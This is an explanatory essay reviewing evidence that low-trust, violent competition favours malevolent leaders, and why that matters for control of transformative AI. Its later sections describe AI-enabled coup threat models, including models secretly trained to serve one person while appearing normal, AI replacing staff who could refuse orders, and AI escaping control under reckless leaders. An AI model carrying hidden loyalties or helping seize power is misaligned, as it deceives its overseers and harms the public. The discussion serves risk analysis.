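# How competitive, low-trust conditions may bring malevolent people to power

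## What is the argument that harsh competition favours malevolent leaders?

Malevolence is a tendency to disregard other people's well-being or to want them harmed. Most people have a little of it, and a few have a great deal. One explanation for why highly malevolent people seem to end up leading states is that harsh conditions favour them. Where contenders win power by violence, betrayal or unrestrained competition, scruples are a handicap, so people without scruples should win disproportionately often.

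Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, made this idea part of a larger argument about the far future. They argued that malevolent people often reach power, that they have done great harm with it, and that advanced technology could make such harm permanent. Their essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent suffering on a very large scale, funded Althaus's work on it.

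To support the claim about reaching power, Althaus and Baumann cite dictators, chiefly Hitler, Mao and Stalin, but also Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu and others. They add, more cautiously, that malevolent traits may be more common among business, military and political leaders than in the general population. The list of dictators shows that such people can reach the top, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out the rivals who failed, some of whom may have been just as ruthless.

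The two authors concede that hindsight complicates the evidence on the harm malevolent leaders do. Historians and journalists look harder for cruelty in a leader who presided over a catastrophe, and may overlook it in one whose rule went well. The authors also accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more in history than individual personalities. But they argue that leaders still make a difference, at least in autocracies. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm.

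The last step concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Every tyrant so far has been mortal, but Althaus and Baumann fear that a malevolent ruler with such technology could bring about lock-in, a state in which particular rulers or values become permanent or nearly so.

### Dark traits and the people who escape diagnosis

Althaus and Baumann describe malevolence through the Dark Tetrad, four correlated personality traits:

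- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and a strong appetite for power or wealth.
- Narcissism combines an inflated sense of one's own importance with a craving for admiration and little empathy.
- Psychopathy joins callousness and a lack of guilt to boldness, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

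Without sadism, the set goes by the name of the Dark Triad.

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. From these correlations psychologists infer a common core, the Dark Factor or D, much as they infer general intelligence from the correlations between mental tests. They usually measure D by questionnaire. Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common…*, define D as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing losses to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. A person high in D may therefore sincerely feel in the right.

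The same study shows why the Dark Triad and Tetrad should be used with care. Horsten and her co-authors measured 16 dark traits in 1,676 members of a German online panel, estimated D from all of them, and then re-estimated it from 63,002 smaller combinations of those traits. The Triad and the Tetrad each correlated with the full D at 0.85, while the typical set of four traits correlated at 0.90. Much of the shortfall came from a narcissism scale that measures the wish for admiration, much of which is harmless. A politician who scores high on this scale may therefore be vain and confident without being especially callous, and studies that rely on it can overstate how malevolent leaders are.

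Althaus and Baumann worry most about malevolent people who are controlled and strategic. They illustrate this with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a trained rater scores 20 items from an interview and the person's files. One group of items covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt; another covers impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Someone who scores high on both is likely to end up in prison, but someone cruel, manipulative and patient has no reason to see a therapist, commits no crime that a court can prove, and may pass for a selfless visionary. Clinicians therefore diagnose an unrepresentative group of malevolent people, and researchers who recruit in prisons study much the same group.

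This is plausible but hard to test, since the most worrying people are by definition the hardest to observe. A follow-up essay from 2024, *What is malevolence?*, adds that a clever person can pass any existing test for malevolence by lying or acting. It also warns against looking for cartoon villains. According to the essay, Stalin probably had strongly elevated dark traits, yet he repeatedly risked imprisonment and death for communism.

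### Four reasons why the powerful might score high

If a survey found that heads of government score higher on dark traits than the people they govern, several different processes could explain the result.

One is self-selection, in which people with the trait seek power more often than others do. In *Corruptible*, the political scientist Brian Klaas describes a 2007 experiment in which researchers placed two advertisements in college towns, one for a psychology study and one for a psychology study of prison life. Those who answered the prison advertisement scored far higher on abusive and power-hungry traits. The setting also affects who seeks power. In another study Klaas describes, students rolled a die 42 times, reported their own results, and were paid more for reporting more sixes. In India, where the civil service had a reputation for graft, the students who cheated were disproportionately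 those who planned to join it. In Denmark, the honest students were more likely to want to be civil servants. The study recorded the students' career plans but not who got the jobs.

Selection in the strict sense occurs when, among people already competing, those with the trait win or keep power more often than other contenders. Klaas suspects that the two processes compound each other. In a passage that Econlib's *Can We Pick Better Leaders?* quotes, he describes a "double effect" in which dark traits make people crave power and can also make them better at getting it. *What is malevolence?* also treats motivation and ability separately, and adds the retention of power, for which it finds little direct evidence.

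Another process is corruption by power, in which holding power makes a person's conduct worse. In *Brian Klaas on Power and the Temptation of Corruption*, an interview on the podcast Mindscape, Klaas says there is strong evidence both that corruptible people seek power and that power changes people. But he calls the laboratory studies somewhat flimsy, because experimenters can't make a volunteer president.

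Finally, leaders may score high on D because they grew up in a harsh society where many people do. The University of Copenhagen's *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025) describes a study of nearly 2 million people in 183 countries. Countries with more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about 20 years earlier tended to have higher average D scores, and the correlation was moderate. Ingo Zettler, one of the researchers, interprets this as people learning to put themselves first where others break rules without consequences. However, the data are correlational, and countries differ in many other ways, including how their citizens answer questionnaires.

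A finding that leaders score high on malevolent traits doesn't show which process is responsible, because each requires a different comparison. Self-selection should show up among everyone who seeks office, including those who lose. To detect selection, researchers have to compare winners with the candidates they beat, and to detect corruption by power, they have to measure the same people before and after they take office. Comparing leaders with their own compatriots removes the effect of a harsh society.

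### How selection would work

Althaus and Baumann describe the mechanism in one sentence of an appendix to their 2020 essay. They write that where politics is unstable and the rule of law is absent, people who are reluctant to murder and betray will be at a "considerable disadvantage". The several parts of that sentence do not all support the same conclusion.

First, a contender who is willing to kill has every option that a scrupulous one has, and more. Where courts and police work well, that willingness is little help, because killing a rival usually ends the killer's career. In a low-trust setting, where agreements and rules are poorly enforced and people expect betrayal, killing a rival can help a contender gain power.

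Harsh competition also affects who survives. A scrupulous contender who holds back from attacking rivals leaves them free to strike when they choose. Over several rounds, this removes people who hesitate. Those who remain may also strike first out of fear, even if they have ordinary scruples, so a purge alone is poor evidence about the personality of whoever ordered it.

The winners must then decide whom to trust with the use of force. A faction in danger needs people to run its militias, prisons and secret police, and may prefer those who will use violence without hesitation. People in these posts are well placed to take over the faction. But allies also have strong reason to keep weapons away from anyone they expect to betray them, and a known traitor may find no coalition to join. How much this protects them depends on whether they can tell who is dangerous. Althaus and Baumann doubt that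 they can, and note that Truman's impression after dealing with Stalin was that he would keep his agreements.

In their essay, Althaus and Baumann discuss the conditions that favour malevolent people only briefly and tentatively. They think it plausible that political instability, especially revolution, and the absence of the rule of law help such people rise. They expect that less combative politics would make it harder for them to gain power. They mention military conflict only in a list of other potential factors, alongside ethnic and religious conflict, inequality, poverty and widespread grievance.

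In the essay, arms races appear mainly as one of the things that malevolent leaders make worse, along with great-power war and the risk of nuclear war. The claim that an arms race itself brings malevolent people to power extends the essay's argument. This is a natural extension, since an arms race is a competition under distrust, but the argument applies only loosely. States and companies race against each other, while their leaders win their posts inside their own state or company, where the rules may still hold.

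According to a footnote, if a society fills its offices by lot or inheritance instead of competition, malevolent people should be as common among its rulers as in the general population. That could be an improvement where a hard contest for office favours the ruthless, though a good selection procedure could do better than chance. The reasoning is sound for the lottery but weaker for hereditary monarchy. Founders of dynasties have often won their thrones by force, and Althaus and Baumann themselves hold that genes influence dark traits.

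### How common malevolence is to begin with

The baseline for the whole argument is thus how common malevolence is in the general population, and estimates of this vary a good deal. *What is malevolence?* takes its main figures for psychopathy from *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults from Europe, North America and Australia.

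| Samples pooled | Prevalence of psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples, all instruments | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or its short version only | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments only | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

Individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, so the average of 4.5% describes none of them very well. The figure of 12.9%, which seems most relevant to people in power, comes from three samples totalling 668 people: American managers and executives, Australian purchasing professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom were low-level employees. Each study used a different instrument. The study of purchasing professionals counted anyone at least 1.5 standard deviations above the norm, a threshold that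 about 7% of the reference population would meet if scores follow a bell curve.

Part of the disagreement is about what psychopathy is. The follow-up argues that 4.5% is a better estimate than 1.2% because the PCL-R gives too much weight to criminal behaviour, which the most dangerous people avoid or conceal. It adds that self-reports probably run low, because few people like to admit to such traits. A later study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), applied six definitions to the personality scores of 682 people and arrived at lower figures than 4.5%, about 0.55% for clinical psychopathy and 1.65% for a milder, subclinical form. Psychology students recruited the participants from among their relatives and friends, so the sample was not random.

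Estimates of narcissism have the same problem. *What is malevolence?* reports that in one survey of 43,093 American adults, the rate of narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2% if only one of the counted symptoms had to cause distress or impairment, and 1.0% if all of them did. D is measured on a scale rather than diagnosed. About 3% of the people who took the questionnaire on the Dark Factor website scored as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement in it, a level the follow-up describes as concerning in a person with influence over transformative AI. These people are not a random sample either.

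### Three rounds of competition

A small calculation, purely illustrative, shows what selection could do to such numbers. Suppose that 3% of the contenders for power are ruthless and that everyone must get through three rounds, perhaps by rising within a faction, defeating the other factions and then holding off one's own allies. Let *m* be the chance that a ruthless contender gets through a round, divided by the chance that any other contender does. Then

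odds after three rounds = starting odds × *m*³

The starting odds are 3 to 97. If *m* is 2, each round doubles these odds, so the ruthless make up about 6% of those left after one round, 11% after two and 20% of the final winners after three. If *m* is 0.8, because colleagues notice and block some of the ruthless, their share of the final winners falls to about 1.6%.

The base rate matters less as *m* rises. When *m* is 2, malevolent people make up 9% of winners if the base rate is 1.2%, and 27% if it is 4.5%. When *m* is 10, those shares are 92% and 98%. The follow-up essay makes a similar point, that some environments, such as autocracies, may select so strongly for malevolence that its prevalence in the population barely matters.

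The claim about harsh competition is that *m* is above 1 where people win power by force or treachery, and that it rises as rules and trust break down. Self-selection and a harsh upbringing affect the starting odds instead, and corruption by power changes people whatever those odds were. Critics can accept every base rate in the table and still argue that *m* is close to 1, or below it, in most places where people compete for power.

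## Do coups, wars and low trust really put more ruthless people in charge?

No available study compares people who won power by force with the rivals they beat, using a measure of character taken before the contest. Political scientists have career records for thousands of leaders, including many who fought their way to power, but no personality tests for them. Psychologists have given such tests mostly to students, employees and candidates in peaceful countries.

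### Revolutionaries, rebels and soldiers

The broadest evidence on violent careers comes from research into why states go to war. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) recorded whether more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004 had served in an army, seen combat or fought in a rebel group. They then looked at which leaders started military disputes with other states. Former rebels and leaders who had served in an army but never seen combat were among the most likely to do so. Combat veterans were no more likely than other leaders to start disputes, except where civilians had weak control over the army.

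That exception fits the selection claim fairly well. Horowitz and Stam argue that orderly politics screens out the most aggressive soldiers. After the Second World War, for example, Eisenhower became president, while the more belligerent generals LeMay and MacArthur did not. Officers who take power by coup don't go through this screening. But Horowitz and Stam also attribute the pattern to socialisation, since armies outside civilian control may teach their officers to rely on force.

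It is also unclear how much a rebel past reveals about character. Horowitz and Stam infer that rebels tolerate risk, because most rebellions fail and the losers often go to prison or die. But people can tolerate risk without disregarding others. In most decades, between 20% and 30% of leaders had been rebels, including Europeans who joined the resistance in the Second World War and leaders of newly independent colonies. Horowitz and Stam also cite a study of Burundi in which people from villages exposed to fighting were more willing to take risks and more altruistic.

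Revolutions can change the limits on a leader's power as well as who leads. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2014) builds on earlier findings that revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power. It shows that revolutions often end in personalist dictatorships, regimes whose institutions are too weak to constrain or punish the leader. These revolutions were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than revolutions that produced other forms of government.

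A ruler with an ordinary personality might also start more wars if nobody could stop him, so the aggression of these regimes is weak evidence about their rulers' character. But a ruthless winner has more reason to dismantle the institutions that could restrain him, so the dictatorship may be partly a result of who won. *Revolutionary Pathways* (Colgan and Lucas, 2017) separates the effects of the new leader's government from those of the revolution itself, which disrupts relations with other states no matter who takes over.

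Starting a mass killing suggests malevolence more strongly than starting a dispute with a neighbouring state. Using data from 1955 to 2004, *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim, 2018) found that revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to begin genocide or politicide, the mass killing of political opponents. Kim's explanation is that revolutionaries are committed to transforming society, tolerate risk, regard violence as appropriate and effective, and often command disciplined organisations that can carry out the killing. A leader could fit that description without being sadistic or seeking personal gain, and would be about as dangerous.

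All these researchers compare leaders with other leaders and leave out defeated rebels and failed plotters, so they can't tell whether the more ruthless contenders won. They also observe aggression only after leaders take office, so power may have made the leaders more aggressive.

### Ratings from a distance

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) came closer to measuring malevolent traits. More than 1,800 scholars of politics rated 157 candidates from 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. On average, about six experts rated each candidate, using only two questions for each dark trait. Nai and Toros separately classed 14 of the candidates as right-wing autocrats, based on how political and media observers usually described them. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

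| Trait | 14 autocrats | 143 other candidates | Other candidates on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The gap in psychopathy is large, at about 1.2 standard deviations. Nai and Toros report 0.67, but their formula is meant for groups of equal size, and they compare 14 leaders with 143 others. Comparing the 14 with other right-wing candidates is fairer, since all 14 are on the right. This shrinks the gaps by roughly 35 to 45%, and the difference in Machiavellianism narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

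However, the raters knew how these politicians had behaved. An expert who has watched a leader threaten judges and journalists will probably rate him as callous, and the same conduct leads observers to call him an autocrat. The two judgements therefore overlap, even though Nai and Toros never asked the experts who was autocratic.

The study also can't isolate the effect of selection, let alone that of coups. All 14 autocrats came to power through elections, and Nai and Toros deliberately excluded from this group far-right leaders who had failed to win national power. Self-selection, selection, corruption by power and a harsh upbringing could each produce the gap in the table.

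A different analysis of the same expert survey is a better test of selection because it includes losers as well as winners. According to *A scoping review of research literature* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025), an extra point of rated psychopathy in this analysis went with a 6% higher vote share, while Machiavellianism made no significant difference. This suggests that *m*, the relative chance of success for ruthless contenders, could be above 1 even in ordinary elections. But the experts gave their ratings after the vote, and knowing who had won may have led them to see more boldness and ruthlessness in the winners.

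Research on politicians depends heavily on such ratings. Smith and colleagues found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians, 32 of which relied wholly or partly on judgements made from a distance. Fifteen used one or both of the same two expert datasets. Voters are no more neutral as raters, since partisans in several American studies saw darker traits in the other side's candidate. Only seven studies involved politicians directly, all in Germany, the United States or the United Kingdom, where leaders do not currently come to power by coup.

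Politicians look better in self-ratings than in expert ratings. Nai and Toros cite a study in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on self-rated honesty and humility. In Nai and Toros's own expert ratings, however, narcissism had the highest average of the eight traits measured. The difference may arise because experts are too cynical about politicians, because politicians flatter themselves, or both.

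The review also covers outside ratings of Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il, all of whom scored high for sadism as well as narcissism. These are rare attempts to measure sadism in dictators, but ratings of three men already notorious for cruelty can't show how common the trait is among people who seize power. Kim also didn't seize power, but inherited it from his father.

### Who wants a government job where trust is low?

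There is better evidence on low trust, but it concerns who wants to work for the state, not who comes to rule it. Klaas's example of Indian and Danish students who cheat at dice comes from two separate studies. In the Indian study, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014), 669 final-year students in Bangalore each reported the results of 42 dice rolls. Hanna and Wang couldn't prove that any one student had lied, but 34% reported totals so high that an honest player would exceed them less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

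Hanna and Wang also checked whether the game predicts real misconduct. They gave it to 165 government nurses. Researchers had already recorded the nurses' attendance through random checks over two years. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent, so the game does seem to measure something relevant to conduct at work.

A simple model in the same paper shows how the setting could affect who applies. Leaving aside the cost of preparing for the civil service exam, a person chooses government if

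*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*)

Here *k* is the government wage, *f*(*A*) is what someone of ability *A* could earn in a private firm, and *g* is the extra value of a government job to a person with public spirit *P* and a propensity to cheat *C*. A high *C* makes the job more attractive where officials can safely take bribes, but it adds little where they would probably be caught, and a dishonest person may then do better in business.

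In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015) found the opposite pattern in Denmark. They ran an online experiment with students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. The students won money for guessing dice rolls correctly, but reported their guesses only after seeing the result. Between 17% and 23% cheated practically every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest.

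The contrast fits the idea that weak rules attract dishonest people, but India and Denmark differ in much besides trust. Danish public jobs pay relatively badly, and the dishonest students cared more about money. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. Low pay may keep cheats out of the Danish civil service as much as strict rules do. Both papers cite an Indonesian experiment in which students' behaviour in a corruption game did not predict whether they wanted a public job. It had only 60 participants, and they may have behaved more cautiously because the game was openly about corruption.

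The dice studies are good evidence on self-selection, at least into the civil service, but not on who gets hired or promoted. The Indian nurses cheated much less than the students, with about 9% exceeding the threshold, compared with 34% of students. But nurses and students differ in too many ways for this to count as evidence that the state screens out cheats. Lying about dice for a few dollars is also much less serious than malevolence.

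Low trust could also shape the people from whom leaders come. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries*, a study of 183 countries by Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), is based on this idea. According to the University of Copenhagen, the researchers also found the pattern among 144,000 Americans, with higher scores on D, the common core of dark traits, in Louisiana and Nevada than in Utah and Vermont.

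The study does not establish that social conditions cause differences in personality, although its title uses the word "explain." Zettler and colleagues had no reform or sudden shock that would let them compare places where corruption changed with similar places where it didn't. They measured social conditions about 20 years before personality, but this helps only a little, because corruption and poverty usually persist, as do any local habits that might have produced them. Even if bad conditions do make more people malevolent, that would affect how many contenders for power are malevolent and would not show that they win more often.

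### Disagreeable people at work

The best evidence against a general advantage for ruthless people comes from ordinary careers. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, used a standard questionnaire to measure the personalities of students at three American universities between 1999 and 2008, before they entered the labour market. In 2018, an average of 14 years later, 457 of them reported their rank, influence over decisions and control over subordinates. A second study followed another 214 people in the same way and also collected ratings of them from 540 coworkers.

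Disagreeableness is a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it had 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.020 more in the second, but neither figure differs reliably from zero. The corresponding figures for extraversion were 0.25 and 0.24. Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones.

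The second study also suggests why. Anderson and colleagues asked participants and their coworkers about four kinds of behaviour, all of which correlated with having more power.

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with disagreeableness about 14 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating and aggressive | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Generous and caring | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Politically skilled, such as building alliances | 0.49 | −0.09 (not significant) |
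| Competent | 0.45 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with higher power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with lower power. Anderson and colleagues estimate the first effect at +0.11 and the second at −0.16 for each standard deviation of disagreeableness, so the two roughly cancel out. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, and promotion may itself give people more opportunity to intimidate others.

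Anderson and colleagues also tested a mild version of the claim about harsh competition. Participants rated how aggressive, suspicious, political and selfish their organisation was, and disagreeable people had no significant advantage in the more combative ones. The estimates in both studies were in the direction the selection claim predicts (0.069 and 0.03), but chance could easily explain that. The typical workplace scored only about 3 out of 7 for combativeness, so the sample probably included few really vicious ones.

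Because the personality tests came first, this design separates the selection of nasty people from the corrupting effect of power better than any of the studies of politicians. Anderson and colleagues suggest that power itself may cause powerful people to behave badly, but their data give this little support. When they used personality scores from 2018 instead, disagreeableness still had no relationship with power. If high rank had made people nastier, the powerful should have scored higher on disagreeableness by then, unless they failed to notice the change in themselves or were unwilling to admit it.

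A null result across all employees also doesn't rule out a substantial effect on who reaches the very top. If disagreeableness and power both follow bell curves, a coefficient of 0.045 means that someone two standard deviations more disagreeable than average is about 1.3 times as likely as an average person to reach the most powerful 1%. The larger study's confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.14 corresponds to a ratio between about 0.8 and 2.1. The study therefore makes a very large advantage unlikely in American organisations, but it is compatible with a doubled chance of reaching the top, or with a modest handicap. It also can't have included many highly malevolent people. If psychopathy was as common among the 457 as the general estimates of 1.2% to 4.5% imply, the group included between about 5 and 21 psychopaths.

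The result may not hold in places where people can kill or jail their rivals. In an office, a bully's colleagues can stop helping, warn others or find another job, which is presumably why a lack of generosity reduces people's power so much. Under a violent regime, people may be too frightened to do any of these things. Intimidation would add more to a person's power and lost goodwill would take less away, so ruthless people could have an overall advantage. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeableness helps people gain power in organisations where relationships matter little, and whether it helps them keep power once they have it.

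Even in violent politics, people seeking power need allies, and potential allies will shun a likely traitor if they can recognise one. The existing studies don't measure how often people can recognise likely traitors.

### Arms races

None of these studies tests whether arms races bring malevolent people to power. The nearest thing to evidence is Horowitz and Stam's discussion of whether countries in danger choose different leaders. They argue that a threatened country would look for competence in war and therefore favour people with military experience. In most regimes this would bring in combat veterans, who are not unusually quick to start disputes. Horowitz and Stam add that most countries can't replace a leader whenever a threat appears, and that the economy and other domestic issues usually decide who wins. George H. W. Bush, for example, lost the presidency soon after defeating Iraq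 in 1991.

These points count against a simple link between external danger and ruthless leaders, but they are less reassuring about a race that lasts many years, because leadership could change several times under threat. A company's board can also usually replace a chief executive faster than a country can replace a president. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare the people promoted before a race with those promoted during it, within the same governments or companies.

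## Why would it matter who controls transformative AI?

If ruthless people win power more often, this matters only as far as rulers' characters affect what happens under them. Tolstoy thought so-called great leaders were little more than labels for events beyond anyone's control, while Carlyle thought great men made history. Althaus and Baumann take the middle position that leaders matter at least in autocracies.

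### Do individual leaders change outcomes?

They argue from history by comparing rulers of broadly similar regimes. Besides Gorbachev, they cite Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius as men who rose within fairly autocratic systems and governed relatively well. If the system determined everything, these men should have ruled much like other autocrats. But the rulers' countries and periods differed in many other ways, and people infer a past ruler's character largely from how he ruled, so these comparisons can't easily isolate the effect of personality.

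Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found a cleaner test. Leaders often lose office because of the economy, so a change in growth under a new leader may have nothing to do with that leader. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 changes of leader between 1945 and 2000 in which the old leader died in office from natural causes or an accident. They left out assassinations, which may reflect wider turmoil. For each death, they compared average growth in the *T* years before it with average growth in the *T* years after. The variance of the difference is

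2σ²/*T* + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ² is the ordinary yearly variation in growth, θ is the effect on growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If leaders make no difference, θ is zero and only the first term remains. Growth changed by more than that term alone, and the excess implies a θ of about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to contest the ruler's decisions, but not in democracies.

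This test can miss the damage done by a series of equally ruthless rulers. If harsh competition kept producing such rulers, ρ would be close to 1 and the formula's second term would almost vanish, even if each of them did great damage.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different method, measuring how closely changes in growth lined up with leaders' terms. They then shuffled the order of each country's leaders many times to see how much of this could be chance. They too found that national leaders affect the economy, and more so in autocracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, are more sceptical because they found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. Berry and Fowler report that Easterly and Pennings also argue that leaders matter at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. Leaders as a group therefore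 seem to matter, but researchers can rarely tell from the data which ones helped and which did harm.

None of this work measures malevolence, and an incompetent leader can ruin an economy without being cruel. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that they could have missed a change.

Many political scientists explain repression by a ruler's incentives. A dictator who depends on a few generals and officials can keep power by rewarding them at everyone else's expense, whatever his personality. One critic of Althaus and Baumann's essay cites data on 109 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996, in which torture was slightly more common where several parties were legal. The critic argues that regimes that tolerate some dissent use torture to enforce its limits, whereas if rulers' narcissism explained torture, we would expect more of it where all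 dissent is illegal. But the gap was only about 0.3 standard deviations, small enough that personality could easily matter too.

The same critic argues that Abraham Lincoln and Richard Nixon seem to have had many malevolent traits, yet mostly refrained from killing their opponents because an American president has little to gain from it. The critic bases this on an impression of the two men rather than a measurement. A defender of the essay replies that democracies probably both select less for malevolence and leave malevolent leaders less room to act. The critic also concedes that many leaders have simply stepped down after losing the support of their ruling coalitions, and calls this strong evidence that personality matters.

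If institutions were the main restraint on a president like Nixon, it matters a great deal whether they could still restrain a leader who controlled advanced AI.

### Fanaticism and malevolence

Ideology is the other main alternative to personality as an explanation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay that Althaus co-wrote, calls fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. The two exceptions are Leopold II's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which the essay attributes mainly to geopolitical competition. The ten atrocities account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in the period's 116 deadliest events.

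Althaus and his co-authors, who say they aren't historians, classified these events themselves. Their definition also makes the result somewhat less surprising, because anyone who organises a mass killing has shown a willingness to use violence. But certainty and hatred of an out-group are separate requirements, and it is hard to explain the Holocaust without them.

The essay treats fanaticism and malevolence as distinct causes that reinforce each other. Many fanatics act from sincere conviction and will die for their cause, while malevolent people are usually self-centred. But people with strong dark traits are more drawn to ideologies that justify violence, and the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had such traits. Narcissism may lead them to invent or repackage a doctrine, and psychopathy and Machiavellianism help them carry out the violence it calls for. The doctrine also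 gives them millions of followers too devoted to notice what their leader is like.

On this account, Hitler's personality and Nazism each made the other more dangerous, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the Holocaust. According to the essay, Hitler, Lenin and Mao were committed to violence years before they took power, so power did not create their convictions. But millions of other people had to share those convictions, or at least go along with them.

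### What changes when AI can replace the followers

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom could refuse an order, work slowly or change sides. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. AI that can do their work and obeys one person would remove the need to persuade them.

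In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways advanced AI could lead to a coup. In one, the head of a state or company replaces staff with AI systems loyal to that person. An army might, for example, train its AI systems to obey the president instead of the law. The president could then order them to suppress protests or keep an opponent out of office, without relying on officers who might refuse.

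Another route is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company, perhaps its chief executive, could train a model to serve that person's interests while appearing to work normally. 80,000 Hours explains that such a model could pass the loyalty on to later generations of AI if it helped to build them. Governments and armies might then install the systems without knowing whom they served. The danger is greatest if one company is so far ahead that outsiders have no comparable AI to check its models with.

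The remaining route is exclusive access to very capable AI. A small group might use it to plan a coup, break into an army's computers or persuade officials to give way, while everyone else had only weaker systems. The group's lead could grow quickly if its AI also did the research needed to build better AI.

Seizing one government wouldn't amount to controlling the world, and armies have good reason to test AI systems before trusting them with weapons. Mature democracies have had almost no coups. But a conspiracy doesn't always need overwhelming force. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

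AI could also strengthen selection for ruthlessness. In the workplaces that Anderson and colleagues studied, disagreeable people's lack of generosity seemed to reduce their power, presumably because they needed their colleagues' goodwill. A leader whose staff are mostly obedient AI systems has less need to be liked, and less reason to worry that former allies will warn others.

### What a malevolent ruler might do

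Althaus and Baumann describe several ways in which malevolent people could make advanced AI more dangerous. First, people high in psychopathy take more extreme risks, so a malevolent head of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. The resulting AI might then escape human control, even if no one had seized power.

A second danger comes from bargaining between powerful rivals. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to make more threats and try less hard to find a peaceful compromise, so their conflicts would be more likely to end in catastrophe. AI systems might also pick up these leaders' readiness to carry out threats. The evidence that malevolent people make more threats is indirect. It includes high rates of antisocial personality disorder among criminals, many of them convicted robbers or extortionists, and a study that linked dark traits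 to threats of punishment at work. Neither is much help in predicting how a head of state would negotiate with a nuclear power.

Deliberate cruelty is the most disturbing possibility. A sadistic ruler with advanced technology could cause suffering on a scale that no earlier tyrant could manage. A desire to punish could also motivate such cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that asked about creating a hell to punish evil people with unbearable pain forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently endorsed the idea, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Endorsing a hell in a survey is easy, and few of these people would necessarily create one. But a screen for psychopathy or sadism could miss them, since many may believe that they are defending justice.

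The final danger is lock-in, meaning that a tyranny could last indefinitely. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had possessed obedient AI and the technology to copy his mind into a computer and so never die. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar adds that even a tyranny whose ruler could die might last much longer than earlier ones. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind visibly more successful rivals. A state that controlled the whole world would face neither problem. If several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent division of territory, leaving some people under tyranny indefinitely.

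These scenarios all depend on technology that may never work as described. Althaus and Baumann say the evidence is fairly weak even for a link between malevolent leaders and more familiar harms, such as war and corruption. Their argument relies heavily on how bad and how permanent the worst outcomes would be.

### Does the race to build AI favour ruthless people?

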